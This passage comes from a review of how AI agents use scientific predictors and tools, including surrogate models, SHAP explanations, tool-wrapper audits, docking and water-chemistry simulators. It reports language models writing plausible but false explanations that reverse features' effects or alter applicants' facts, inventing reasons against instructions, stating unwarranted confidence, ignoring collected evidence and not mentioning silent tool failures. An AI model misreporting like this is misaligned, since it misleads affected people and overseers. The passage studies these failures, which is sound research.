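A predictor can also fail on familiar elements, or on a material where its benchmark score is excellent. *MLIP Detective* (Okuno, Charoenphakdee et al., 2026) uses agents to find such failures in models that predict the energies of groups of atoms. One agent studies a model's benchmark results and proposes where the model might fail. Other agents test the proposal with simulations that need little compute, looking for disagreement with separately trained models or violations of physical constraints. A human expert then receives the most suspicious case, along with the code and the inputs for a check with density functional theory.

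In one search, the agents found that a model called MACE-MPA-0 predicted an energy 3.09 eV higher for an oxygen atom bonded to a nickel surface than for the atom and the surface apart, although oxygen binds strongly to nickel. The agents then tested all 112 pairings of 14 metals with 8 atoms or molecules. The same anomaly appeared in 27 of the 40 pairings of certain metals with oxygen or fluorine, and in none of the other 72. The likely cause was that the training data mixed energies from two incompatible versions of density functional theory, so using the model only on systems similar to those data would not have prevented the error.

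Agreement between models would not have been much protection either. SevenNet-Omni, another model in the comparison, can make predictions in the style of different training collections. When the agents switched it to the style of the collection behind MACE-MPA-0, its energies for the affected combinations rose by an average of 4.8 eV, while its energies for the other combinations barely changed. Two models trained on that collection would therefore probably share the error.

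An earlier version of the system found a different kind of failure. MACE-MPA-0 matched the measured binding energy of carbon monoxide on a copper surface to within 0.04 eV, its best result in the benchmark. But the benchmark tested only the molecule's resting position. As the molecule left the surface, the model predicted an energy barrier of 0.208 eV, while density functional theory gave 0.022 eV. A validity range must therefore cover the quantity the agent requests as well as the material.

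These individual cases don't show how many failures the agents miss. Other researchers had already reported the problem with the mixed training data, and the language model may have learned of it during training. Still, the test that exposed the nickel error needs only three energies from the predictor (for the combined system, the bare surface and the separate atom), so an agent could run it before using the result.

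### Who checks the surrogate

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, argues that surrogates shift the work of verification rather than remove it. A passed test shows that a program behaves as intended on that input. A high confidence score from a predictor, such as a protein model's pLDDT, shows only that the predictor was often right on similar cases, not whether the present case is similar. To find out, a reviewer would need to know how the developers calibrated the predictor, or repeat the slow calculation that the surrogate replaces. The survey adds that the field has no standard protocol for when an agent should accept a surrogate's output and when it should run that calculation.

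This argument is strongest when a tool returns only a value and a confidence. Out-of-range predictions are easier to catch if the tool also returns the limits of its valid range, or if a sample of predictions is recalculated, as was done for LLEMA. Range limits alone are not enough, for example with MACE-MPA-0, which was trained on mixed data.

*Instrumented data for causal scientific machine learning* (Wilke, 2026) proposes that an agent could still use simulation tools outside their "validation envelope", the set of cases for which someone has checked them, to learn the direction of an effect and its order of magnitude, but not its exact value, as one signal among several. This would suit a surrogate with a constant error, like the one for single-atom catalysts. But even the direction can be wrong. MACE-MPA-0 predicted that oxygen on nickel gains energy where it should lose it, and the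 familiar radar formula gives a velocity with the wrong sign. Before an agent relies on the direction of an effect outside the envelope, it is worth recalculating a few cases with the slower method, as Mok and colleagues did for their catalysts.

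## Explanations that the prediction does not support

When a predictor returns only a number, any explanation for it comes from the agent. For example, the agent might say that compound K dissolves poorly because its rings stack tightly. Some tools also return a feature attribution, a table that divides the prediction among the inputs. Developers increasingly use language models to turn these tables into text for the people affected, such as loan applicants whom a bank has turned down. Researchers can check this text against the table, so it is some of the best evidence of how faithfully language models explain another model's prediction.

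### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

SHAP, the most widely used attribution method, compares a case with a reference. Suppose a bank's predictor gives a typical applicant a 30% risk of default. He wants an 18-month loan and has a healthy account balance and an ordinary credit history. Nora wants a 48-month loan and has a low balance, but her credit history is of a kind that this predictor treats as slightly favourable. The predictor's output changes as Nora's details replace his:

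| Details changed to Nora's | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Loan length | 45% |
| Balance | 40% |
| Loan length and balance | 65% |
| Loan length, balance and credit history | 60% |

The longer loan adds 15 points if it changes before the balance and 25 points if it changes afterwards. Averaged over all possible orders, its SHAP value is +20. The balance gets +15 in the same way, and the credit history gets −5, because it lowers the risk by 5 points in any order. The values add up to the prediction: 30 + 20 + 15 − 5 = 60. For input i out of n inputs, the general formula is

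φᵢ = Σ [|S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and f(S) is the prediction when only the inputs in S have Nora's values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S change before i. Software usually averages over many reference cases instead of using one.

An attribution describes the predictor, not the causes of default. Nora could borrow money from a friend and leave it in her account for a week. The predictor would return a lower risk, but she would be no more able to repay the loan.

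### How accurately language models report an attribution

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, tested five language models on 400 unfavourable decisions, each based on a risk estimated by one of four predictors. The decisions were to refuse a loan to a borrower who might default, deny a promotion to an employee who might leave, require remedial classes for a student who might fail, or reject a law-school application from someone who might fail the bar exam. The last three kinds of decision were hypothetical. Each language model received the person's details, the predicted risk, the cutoff for the decision and the three largest SHAP values, and wrote an explanation of up to 250 words. The language models didn't call the predictors themselves.

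Another model, Grok 4.20, then extracted the claims from each text without seeing the correct answers, and a comparison with the original data gave three scores:

- value accuracy: whether the text states a person's details correctly, such as a 48-month loan
- sign accuracy: whether it says correctly that a feature raised or lowered the risk
- rank accuracy: whether it puts the most important features in the right order

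Each score is the number of correct claims divided by the number of claims Grok could identify, so leaving a value out does not lower a text's score. In a manual check of 100 texts, Grok had extracted everything correctly from 94.

| Model | Value | Rank | Sign | Sign, loans | Sign, promotions | Sign, students | Sign, law school |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 92.4% | 98.6% | 98.0% | 99.3% | 97.7% | 99.3% |
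| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 90.6% | 94.4% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 91.7% | 95.3% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 80.5% | 89.7% | 81.0% | 92.3% | 88.0% | 97.3% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 72.8% | 76.2% | 67.8% | 71.7% | 72.1% | 92.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.5% | 72.5% | 71.2% | 60.5% | 64.0% | 71.0% | 89.2% |

The models rarely copied a number wrongly, but the two small ones often got its effect backwards. In 86% of all sign errors, a model presented a favourable feature as a reason for the unfavourable decision. The two small models did this with 51–59% of favourable features, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 3%. These figures imply that about 40% of the features were favourable, so a model that presented every feature as a reason for the unfavourable decision would have a sign accuracy of about 60%, only about 11 percentage points below GPT-4o-mini's 71.2%.

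### A plausible falsehood

Van den Bulck and colleagues use the term "plausible falsehood" for a statement that sounds reasonable but contradicts the attribution. Many of these falsehoods come from German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 German loans from the 1970s. One category of credit history, as worded in a code table hosted by the University of Iowa, is "critical account/ other credits existing (not at this bank)". This sounds bad, but it lowered the predicted risk. So did having no current account and having no known savings. These three values account for 43% of the sign errors on this dataset. GPT-4o-mini never described them correctly, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 did in 80–94% of cases.

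Suppose Nora's history is "critical". A faithful text would say that it slightly lowered her predicted risk, while a false but plausible one would say, "Your critical credit history also counted against you." If the rest of the false text is correct, its value and rank accuracy are 100% and its sign accuracy is two out of three. Anyone with the SHAP values could catch the mistake by adding them up, because 30 + 20 + 15 + 5 is 70, not 60. But this study prompted the models to leave SHAP values out of the text, so a real applicant could not check.

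The word "critical" may itself be a mistake. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version of the data, the widely used version has "severe errors in the coding information". Even if so, the attribution is still right about what the predictor did with this category. A surprising sign can help a developer find a mislabelled category or a badly trained predictor, and a text that reverses the sign hides that evidence.

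### Expectations and excuses

Van den Bulck and colleagues read the texts behind the differences they found and identified two ways these falsehoods arise. In the first, the language model follows its own expectations instead of the attribution. In the promotion data, having one to five years of work experience always counted in an employee's favour. GPT-4o-mini described it as counting against the employee in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that longer experience "correlates with stability and commitment". The predictor had not learned this pattern, though it may hold for employees in general.

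In the second, the model distorts the facts to justify the decision. For a third of the students, the three most important features all pointed towards passing. They still had to take remedial classes because the cutoff was a predicted failure risk of only 10%. A good explanation would have mentioned the low cutoff, which was in the prompt. Instead, Ministral 14B and Mistral Large described strengths as weaknesses, for instance by writing "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past" to students who had never failed a class. GPT-4o-mini even changed some facts, telling employees who had received outside job offers that they "have had limited external offers".

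Both kinds of error can affect some groups more than others, even if the model does not use group membership. Women in the promotion data were more likely than men to have one to five years of experience, so GPT-4o-mini got the sign of the most important feature right for 37% of women and 70% of men. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 showed no significant differences of this kind.

Despite this accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4.6's explanations were unequal. In the law-school cases, 38% of its explanations for non-white applicants included an assurance that race and gender had played no part, compared with 12% for white applicants. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white, the share fell from 38% to 10%. The assurances took up space, and explanations that contained one mentioned 10.7% of the applicant's less important features, compared with 23.6% for explanations without one.

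### Checking the text against the table

Because the SHAP table contains the correct answers, software can detect a faulty explanation and send it back for revision. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) tests this on 100 texts about five predictors, with four features covered in each text. A language model extracts the value, sign and rank of each feature from a text, and an ordinary program compares them with the table. In the basic version, the model that wrote the text is told only which features have errors and what type they are. In two other versions, a critic also supplies the corrections. The rule-based critic fills in fixed sentences, and the language-model critic condenses those sentences.

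The table shows how many of the 100 texts still had errors after two revisions. At the start, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found errors in 30 of the 100.

| Model in all roles | Error report only | Rule-based critic | Language-model critic | Language-model critic and coherence agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 8 | 9 | 28 |
| GPT-5 | 6 | 10 | 9 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 14 | 7 | 5 | 21 |
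| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 21 | 5 | 8 | 47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23 | 12 | 13 | 28 |

Across the five models, the rule-based critic left 42 faulty texts and the language-model critic left 44. The rules already contain the right answer, so a language model has little to add. The two strongest writers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, did best without a critic, probably because they could find the correction in the original prompt. For Claude, part of the difference comes from false alarms, because the critic's narrow instructions kept Claude from rewording ambiguous phrases, which the extractor then misread.

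The extractor is a weakness of the design because it both decides when a text is good enough and counts the errors that remain. Any error it misses counts as a success. He and Martens did not look for missed errors, citing an earlier test in which a GPT-4o extractor missed none. They found false alarms, including three of the five texts still counted as faulty for DeepSeek with the language-model critic. Letting five models vote on each extraction reduced Claude's count of faulty texts from three to one, but it raised DeepSeek's from five to nine because weaker models outvoted the best extractor.

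Adding an agent that only asks for smoother writing (last column) undid most of the gains and left Mistral Medium with 47 faulty texts. Most of the errors it introduced were in the order of importance, since smoother text often groups related features together. But the agent could also suggest reversing a feature's effect to fit common sense, which would make the explanation plausible but false.

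### Three faults, one of them well measured

An agent explaining a prediction can misreport the prediction or its attribution, invent a reason for it, or draw a causal or practical conclusion that the prediction can't support. Scores for value, sign and rank mainly detect misreporting. They detect an invented reason only if it changes the value, sign or rank, and they do not test conclusions.

A score that checks only the sign or value an explanation gives for an input's effect can miss some misreporting. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, asked GPT-4o to explain a forecast of a French household's weekly electricity use. The attribution started from an average of 177.4 kilowatt-hours (kWh). The time of year added 24.0, consumption six weeks earlier subtracted 13.5, the previous week's subtracted 11.8, and the other inputs subtracted 0.7, for a forecast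 of 175.4. GPT-4o quoted the 24.0 correctly but wrote that seasonal factors had raised the forecast "slightly", although no other input had a larger effect.

Van den Bulck and colleagues gave one of Claude Sonnet 4.6's loan refusals full marks for value, sign and rank, but it has both of the other faults. It states that a low balance "signals limited financial cushion" and so raised concerns about repayment. The attribution shows only that the balance raised the risk predicted by a random forest, which averages the results of many decision trees and does not reason about repayment. The refusal also advises the applicant to ask for a loan of about 18 months instead of 48 and to build up the account balance.

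SHAP values can't establish whether this advice would work. If Nora asked for an 18-month loan, someone who subtracted the loan's SHAP value of 20 points would expect her predicted risk to fall to 40%. The predictor would return 35%, because the longer loan adds 25 points when her balance is low. An agent with access to the predictor could find this out with one more call. Even the new prediction wouldn't establish whether she would be more likely to repay, since a shorter loan means higher monthly payments.

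The text for the applicant also includes "a 70% likelihood of credit risk". This figure is the predictor's output, so it counts as correct, and it would also pass a check that traces each number to its source. But the German data contain a far higher share of bad loans than the bank's real business did, so 70% is probably well above the applicant's actual chance of default.

The prompt partly caused these faults because it required the models to explain why the main features mattered and what the applicant should do next, without giving them evidence about causes or about how the prediction would change. But models also invent reasons against explicit instructions. The prompt stated that the predictor had not used students' health, yet GPT-4o-mini mentioned health in 28% of its texts to students in poor health and 2% of those to students in good health. Nearly half of these mentions presented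 health as affecting the outcome. The researchers' software detected mentions of health, but the researchers had to read the texts to find the false explanations.

### Language models as readers

*Quality Without Usefulness* used language models instead of people as judges. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the explanations and also judged forecasts with and without them. When judging, they were instructed to act as readers with little background in machine learning. The forecasts covered 60 weeks, and the judges usually saw the SHAP values whether or not they saw an explanation.

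The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the five experiments. In one, the judges estimated the size of the forecast's error. They were right 45.0% of the time without an explanation, 47.9% with the real one and 45.8% with one written for a different week. However, 60 weeks are too few to rule out small benefits.

Lukassen and colleagues also conclude that the mere presence of text increases confidence, but the evidence for this is thin. Average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.81 without an explanation, 3.95 with the real one and 3.90 with the mismatched one. The difference between having no explanation and having the mismatched one just missed statistical significance.

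A test with unreliable forecasts gave a clearer result. The researchers replaced the household's recent consumption with values far outside the seasonal norm, then recalculated the forecast and its attribution. The judges called 30% of these forecasts unreliable when they saw no explanation, but only 15% when they saw one. The explanations accurately described how the predictor had processed the strange inputs, which made the inputs seem normal.

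Part of this effect was a general increase in trust, since the judges also accepted slightly more of the ordinary forecasts, 98.3% instead of 95.0%. But if half of all forecasts were unreliable, the judges' overall accuracy would fall from 62.5% to 56.7%. The result suggests that a faithful explanation can increase overtrust if it leaves out that the inputs are abnormal. This is directly relevant to systems in which one agent reads another's account of a prediction, although both models are now old.

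### People as readers

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested people using a language model's answers to exam questions instead of a predictor's output. Each participant judged whether the answers to eight difficult problems in mathematics, physics or chemistry were right, and half of the answers were wrong. Each condition had 25 participants.

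| Shown with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that both the reasoning and the one-sided argument make people accept more answers, whether the answers are right or wrong. Their figures don't show this for the reasoning, which left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by 4 points, and the two-sided version lowered it by 7. With about 100 judgments of wrong answers per condition, a difference must be roughly 14 points to be distinguishable from chance, so neither change is reliable.

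Participants rated the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer in 83% of cases, more than any other format, although a different model had written the argument afterwards to defend that answer. The actual reasoning of the model that produced the answer got the lowest rating, 56.5%. A developer therefore shouldn't choose a format by asking users what they find helpful. However, these data give no firm evidence that explanations make people accept more wrong answers.

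## Audits and case studies of working scientific agents

In most of the experiments so far, researchers wrote or altered the tool's output themselves. Agents connected to real scientific software meet faults that nobody planted. Four studies from 2026, covering biology, chemistry and materials science, recorded how agents handled these faults. None examines an agent that passes on a patient's risk score, a credit model's output or a weather forecast.

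### Information lost before it reaches the agent

ToolUniverse is a collection of scientific databases and programs that agents can call. Each call goes from the agent through a wrapper to the database's programming interface (API), and the answer returns the same way. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) audited 15 of these resources in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*. They looked for silent failures, in which a call appears to succeed but returns incomplete or ambiguous information without warning the agent or the user.

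They confirmed 91 silent failures in 198 test cases. The API caused 52 of the failures and the wrapper caused 25. The percentages given for each resource imply that about five came from the resources themselves and only about six from the agent's reading. The other three could not be traced to a source.

One of the resources, AMPSphere, is a database of peptides that may kill microbes. Its website includes predicted probabilities that a peptide is active against microbes and that it destroys red blood cells, but its API omits both. Suppose an agent has to choose between two peptides that are equally likely to kill bacteria, one with a 10% chance of destroying red blood cells and the other with an 80% chance. Without these figures, the agent cannot tell which is safer. If it picks the second, the error comes from missing predictions rather than from overtrusting or misreading them, so fixing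 it would require a more complete API, not a better language model.

The agent should still tell the user that it has no data on activity or safety, and it should not describe the peptide as promising. In the audit, the agent generally reported explicit failures, such as refused access, but often did not mention silent ones, such as a results list that the wrapper might have cut short.

Some omissions are easy to fix. The ToolUniverse wrapper for BV-BRC, a database of microbial genomes, discards the estimates of each genome's completeness and contamination that the database's API returns. The wrapper's maintainers could restore them without changing the database. Expression Atlas returned gene-expression values without units, so the agent had to guess which of two common units applied.

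In one of the agent's own errors, it misread a score from ChIP-Atlas, a catalogue of places where proteins bind to DNA. With q for the estimated share of false positives among sites with at least as much support, the score is

S = −10 · log₁₀(q)

A score of 500 therefore means q = 10⁻⁵⁰, and a score of 50 means q = 10⁻⁵. Both are strong evidence, so both sites are almost certainly real. The agent took 500 for a raw count, which would mean that the first site had ten times as much of something as the second. The formula is in the documentation, but the mistake would probably be rarer if the wrapper returned the formula with the score.

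The audit is good evidence that these gaps exist, because two authors reran the tests by hand, but it can't show how common they are. A language model first searched the documentation for likely failures, and the test cases were then designed to trigger them. As Singh and colleagues acknowledge, 91 out of 198 is therefore not a failure rate for ordinary use. They also describe the 15 resources in one place as randomly selected and in another as chosen because the documentation pointed to failures worth investigating.

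The small number of agent errors is just as uncertain, because comparing a website, an API and a wrapper is a good way to find missing fields but reveals little about how an agent will interpret the fields it receives.

### Confident about the wrong pose

Docking programs predict how a drug molecule sits in a protein by generating many candidate positions, called poses, and scoring them. In *AgenticPosesRanker*, Khiari, Mahmoud and Lill (2026) gave a GPT-5 agent the results of several analysis tools for each pose, including how good the molecule's contacts with the protein are, how deeply it is buried and how strained its shape is. The agent had to pick the pose closest to the one in the protein's crystal structure, without seeing the docking program's own score.

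The researchers chose ten protein–molecule pairs for the test, five in which the docking program, Smina, ranks the best pose first and five in which it does not. The agent was right in five of the ten (50%), compared with 7.7% expected from random choice. It kept four of Smina's five successes and corrected one of its five failures, so it did no better than Smina overall. With only ten cases, the 95% confidence interval for the agent's success rate runs from 24% to 76%, so the agent could be much better or much worse than Smina.

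The agent made its worst error, measured against the best available pose, on the enzyme carbonic anhydrase. It chose a pose 5.28 ångströms from the crystal position when one 0.96 ångströms away was available, and it stated high confidence in its choice. In the three other cases that Khiari and colleagues describe in detail, it stated medium confidence and was right twice.

| Measure | Chosen pose | Correct pose |
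|---|---|---|
| Contact quality (higher is better) | 6.52 | 3.23 |
| Atoms buried in the protein | 93.8% | 75.0% |
| Clashes with the protein | 0 | 2 |
| Strain (kcal/mol, lower is better) | 47.08 | 46.45 |
| Penalty for buried polar atoms without a partner | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The chosen pose scored much better than the correct pose on the first three measures. The correct pose scored slightly better on the other two, but the agent gave contacts and burial 32% of the weight each and did not rank the correct pose in its top seven.

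The agent wrote down two reasons for doubt, but neither lowered its confidence. It noted that the strain was implausibly high for all 20 poses, probably because of a limitation of the method. Since this affected every pose, the agent used strain only to break ties. It also warned that water molecules and the positions of hydrogen atoms "might reshuffle close runners-up slightly", but assumed that this could matter only for close rivals. Its confidence seems to have depended on how far the chosen pose led on the available measures, rather than on how often the leading pose is the right one.

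The three medium-confidence cases fit this explanation, because in each, another pose nearly matched or beat the chosen one on contact quality. As in the high-confidence cases, the agent criticized the strain values, and in one of the three it gave them as a reason for limiting its confidence.

Khiari and colleagues regard such caveats as a sign of self-awareness. But the agent's instructions, about 7,800 words long, included a direction to treat strain only as a relative measure, so the remark may just repeat that direction. The agent was also instructed to report low confidence when many poses have similar scores, which encourages it to base its confidence on how far the best score is ahead of the others.

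In this test, a large lead in contact quality was, if anything, a sign that the agent had chosen wrongly. Its wrong choices scored an average of 1.9 standard deviations above the other candidates, while its right choices scored 1.2 above. Ten cases are too few to establish a pattern, but one is plausible because an agent that picks the highest of 20 imperfect scores tends to pick one that is too high.

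Khiari and colleagues attribute the carbonic anhydrase error to the lack of a tool that rewards a pose for placing all its polar atoms near suitable partners. Smina's score includes such a reward, and it was the only part of the score that favoured the correct pose. Adding the tool might not have been enough, because Smina's total favoured the wrong pose when they rescored the two (−7.46 against −2.81, where lower is better), although the original docking scores had put the correct pose first. The contact score's lack of a term for metals may be another gap, since many of the enzyme's inhibitors bind to the zinc ion in its active site. The agent also failed on the other carbonic anhydrase pair in the test.

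One of the tools' numbers was itself misleading. In a case involving the protein FKBP51, the agent rejected the correct pose partly because only 43.2% of its atoms were buried, compared with 56.8% for the pose the agent chose. The tool counts an atom as buried if less than 1 square ångström of its surface is exposed, and five atoms of the correct pose were just over that limit. The correct pose had a smaller total exposed area, at 182 square ångströms compared with 194 for the chosen pose.

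Reading the agent's explanations would not have exposed these errors, because the explanations matched the tools' outputs at least as closely when the agent was wrong as when it was right. Khiari and colleagues compared the weight the agent said it gave each measure with how much the chosen pose stood out on that measure. The median correlation was 0.80 when the agent was right and 0.87 when it was wrong.

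### What agents gain and lose with a simulator

PHREEQC is a program that simulates water chemistry, such as which minerals dissolve. It always returns the same output for the same input, so most errors come from how an agent uses it. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (Zhang, Qomi and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 multiple-choice questions based on 21 simulated scenarios. The agent had to write the input file, run the program, find the relevant value in the output and choose one of four answers.

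Each model had two versions without the simulator, one that answered directly and one that reasoned in writing first. For five of the six models, the simulator raised accuracy by 15.0 to 41.5 percentage points over the better of these two versions. The table compares the agents with the direct version. "Lost" counts questions that a model answered correctly without the simulator and wrongly with it.

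| Model | Without simulator | With simulator | Gained | Lost | Losses expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.0% | 84.0% | 104 | 10 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.0% | 83.5% | 97 | 14 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.0% | 72.5% | 110 | 19 | 15 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.5% | 54.0% | 77 | 24 | 25 |
| GPT-5.1 | 39.0% | 54.0% | 62 | 32 | 36 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that using the simulator made the weaker models lose some of the ability they already had. The last column gives a reason to doubt this. A model that guesses every answer gets about 50 of the 200 questions right, and GPT-5.4 got 54 without the simulator, so many of its "known" answers could have been lucky guesses. If a model's success with the simulator were unrelated to its success without it, the share of its earlier correct answers that it lost would match its overall error rate with the simulator. For Claude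 Opus 4.6, that is 16.5% of 84, or about 14, which is the number it lost. Across the five models, the expected total is 102 losses, and the actual total was 99.

These totals may hide some real losses, because questions that a model can truly answer alone should also be easier with a simulator. Repeating the no-simulator runs, as Yang and colleagues repeated their no-tool runs, would help separate knowledge from luck. The results with the simulator were also unstable, and over four runs GPT-5.1 gave both right and wrong answers to 118 of the 200 questions.

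The analysis of errors is more informative. A geochemist reviewed all 55 of GPT-5.4's mistakes:

| Cause | Errors |
|---|---|
| The input described the wrong problem | 35 |
| The right answer was in the output, but the agent did not use it | 12 |
| The output was not precise enough | 4 |
| The simulation failed | 3 |
| Other | 1 |

The reviewer classed 33 of the 35 faulty inputs as "high-confidence". In most cases, then, the program ran normally and accurately solved a different problem from the intended one. In an example from an earlier review of Claude Opus 4.6, the agent left out a keyword, so PHREEQC kept the pH in the input file instead of calculating the equilibrium value. An agent that reports this pH as a result is reporting a value it assumed.

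The same review found cases where the agent misread correct output. In one, it confused the amount of bicarbonate in the water with the water's total alkalinity, which also includes carbonate and other substances. This resembles GPT-6 Astra's error of taking a share count from the wrong firm.

These results apply most directly to simulators. A trained predictor can fail in the same ways, but it can also be wrong even when the agent uses it correctly.

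### Evidence that agents collect but do not use

GPT-5.4 overlooked a correct answer in its own output 12 times. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of behaviour on a much larger scale in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, running agents more than 25,000 times in eight domains. Some tasks, such as simulating a material, mainly required carrying out a known procedure. Others, such as working out which ions are in a solution, required the agent to form and test hypotheses. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-OSS-120B, all well behind the best models of late 2026.

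To see how the agents reasoned, Ríos-García and colleagues took a sample of the runs and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label each hypothesis, test, piece of evidence and change of belief:

| Pattern | Share of sampled runs |
|---|---|
| The agent never updates a belief | 71% |
| It gathers evidence and goes on without using it | 68% |
| It states a hypothesis without designing a test | 53% |
| It revises a belief after contrary evidence | 26% |
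| It tests a hypothesis with several independent kinds of evidence | 7% |

In one run, an agent was identifying an unknown molecule from its spectra. It proposed a structure that should have produced a signal from six hydrogen atoms, but the measured signal came from three. The agent noted the discrepancy and submitted the structure anyway. In another run, an agent retrieved a list of 20 possible molecules that included the right one, but guessed without consulting it. In a third, an agent gave a simulation program a folder instead of a file, blamed the resulting errors on the heating rate, and kept all six of its hypotheses through three failures.

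The first example is the most relevant to predictors. An agent can notice that a prediction and a measurement disagree and still keep the same conclusion, much as the Qwen models did with the code executor's wrong numbers.

The percentages are harder to interpret than the examples. They count runs that contain a pattern, so 68% is the share of runs in which an agent ignored some evidence, not the share of evidence ignored, and longer runs have more chances to include a lapse. Keeping a belief is also not always a fault, since an agent whose first idea is right may have no reason to change it. Agents left evidence unused in more of the runs on procedural tasks (82%) than on tasks that required testing hypotheses (60%), although they did best on the procedural ones. Much of the evidence unused in procedural tasks may have been harmless to ignore, such as a message confirming a routine step.

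The labels seem fairly reliable. In a check of 25 runs, the labelling model agreed with human experts 95.7% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 92.6% of the time. But 25 runs is a small sample for eight domains, and the labelling model was also one of the three models being tested.

Giving the agents a good start did not help much on the harder tasks. Ríos-García and colleagues started agents with steps from an earlier successful run. On procedural tasks, one or two such steps improved the success rate. When identifying molecules or ions, the agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution. They also struggled to repeat their successes on these two tasks, with less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all of four to six attempts.

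### The model or the software around it

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the language model matters far more than the scaffold, the software that formats its prompts and carries out its tool calls. In their statistical model, the language model's reasoning ability, estimated from separate test questions, accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the scaffold accounted for 1.5%. But they compared only two scaffolds, which differed mainly in how the language model writes its tool calls. The tools and the information they returned were the same in both.

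Larger changes to the software can change scores substantially. On 50 of the PHREEQC questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80% in the software that Zhang and colleagues wrote and 60% in Anthropic's Claude Code. Half of the errors in Claude Code were runs that ended without an answer. GPT-5.4 scored higher in OpenAI's Codex (86%) than in the researchers' software (72%), though a different setting for reasoning effort may explain part of that gap.

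Scores also depended on how the agent received the simulator's output. Some PHREEQC output files are over 800,000 characters long. In the main version of the test, the agent received a table of contents and had to fetch the sections it needed. In another, it received the output directly, cut to 100,000 characters. The three strongest models scored 0.5 to 2.5 points higher with the table of contents, whereas GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 scored 7.5 to 9.5 points lower.

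The sixth model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, had the most trouble with the table of contents. It scored 38.5% without the simulator and 23.5% with it, mainly because on 117 questions it used up its 24 steps looking through the output and never answered. Of its 50 readable answers, 47 were correct. Receiving the output directly doubled its score to 47.0%, with no change to the model or the simulator.

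## Which remedies have been tested

A remedy for overtrust should help when a tool is wrong without doing much damage when it is right. Suppose it raises an agent's accuracy by g points on wrong tool returns and lowers it by c points on correct ones. If a share q of the returns are wrong, overall accuracy changes by

q · g − (1 − q) · c

This is positive only if q is greater than c / (c + g). An instruction that gains 10 points on wrong returns and loses 5 on correct ones therefore helps only if more than a third of the returns are wrong.

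### Instructions in the prompt

Yang and colleagues tested three extra instructions on six models, with the same three tools as in their main experiment:

- COMPARE: before answering, compare the tool's result with what you know and with the constraints of the task.
- VERIFY: if the result conflicts with these, run one check of a different kind instead of repeating the call.
- DISCLOSE: if the evidence conflicts, give the user the competing answers and the basis for each.

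The table shows accuracy when the tools returned correct results, and adoption when they returned plausible errors.

| Tool and measure | No extra instruction | COMPARE | VERIFY | DISCLOSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search: accuracy | 94.2% | 90.9% | 94.2% | 93.3% |
| Search: adoption | 75.4% | 67.6% | 70.0% | 72.0% |
| Sub-agent: accuracy | 68.1% | 63.7% | 69.9% | 66.4% |
| Sub-agent: adoption | 39.0% | 29.3% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
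| Code executor: accuracy | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Code executor: adoption | 40.2% | 31.2% | 30.4% | 38.6% |

VERIFY is the safest of the three, because it lowered adoption for every tool and did not reduce accuracy on average. But with the code executor, agents still adopted about three quarters as many wrong numbers as they did without VERIFY. The effect also varied between models. VERIFY cut GPT-5.4-nano's adoption of the executor's errors from 60.4% to 31.3% but had no effect on Gemma-4-31B. For GPT-5.4-mini, COMPARE worked much better than VERIFY, with adoption at 23.7% rather than 41.3%.

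A check that uses a different method can still repeat the original error. The executor's error factor stayed the same throughout a problem, so even a program that calculated the answer another way returned the same wrong value. To remove the error, an agent had to make the factor cancel. With a factor of 1.1, for example, the executor gives 7.103 for the natural logarithm of 637.1 and 1.008 for that of 2.5. Dividing the first by the second by hand gives the correct logarithm of 637.1 to base 2.5, 7.047. Similarly, an agent that asks a predictor about compound K again, with the structure written differently, will probably get much the same error, so it needs another source to check the prediction.

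COMPARE has a clearer drawback. With the sub-agent, it lowered adoption of false claims by 9.7 points, but it also lowered accuracy on correct reports by 4.4 points. Even if every avoided adoption became a correct summary, the instruction would raise overall accuracy only if more than 31% of the sub-agent's reports were wrong.

Almost the whole loss in search came from Qwen3-30B, whose accuracy with correct results fell from 90.7% to 71.5%. In the test with altered results, it saw the planted answer on only about half of the questions with the instruction, compared with 90% without it. It probably answered many questions without searching, which is undertrust of the tool as a whole. The gain in search is also smaller than it appears. GPT-5.4-mini's adoption of the planted answer fell by 16 points overall, but by only 3 on questions where it saw that answer both with and without the instruction.

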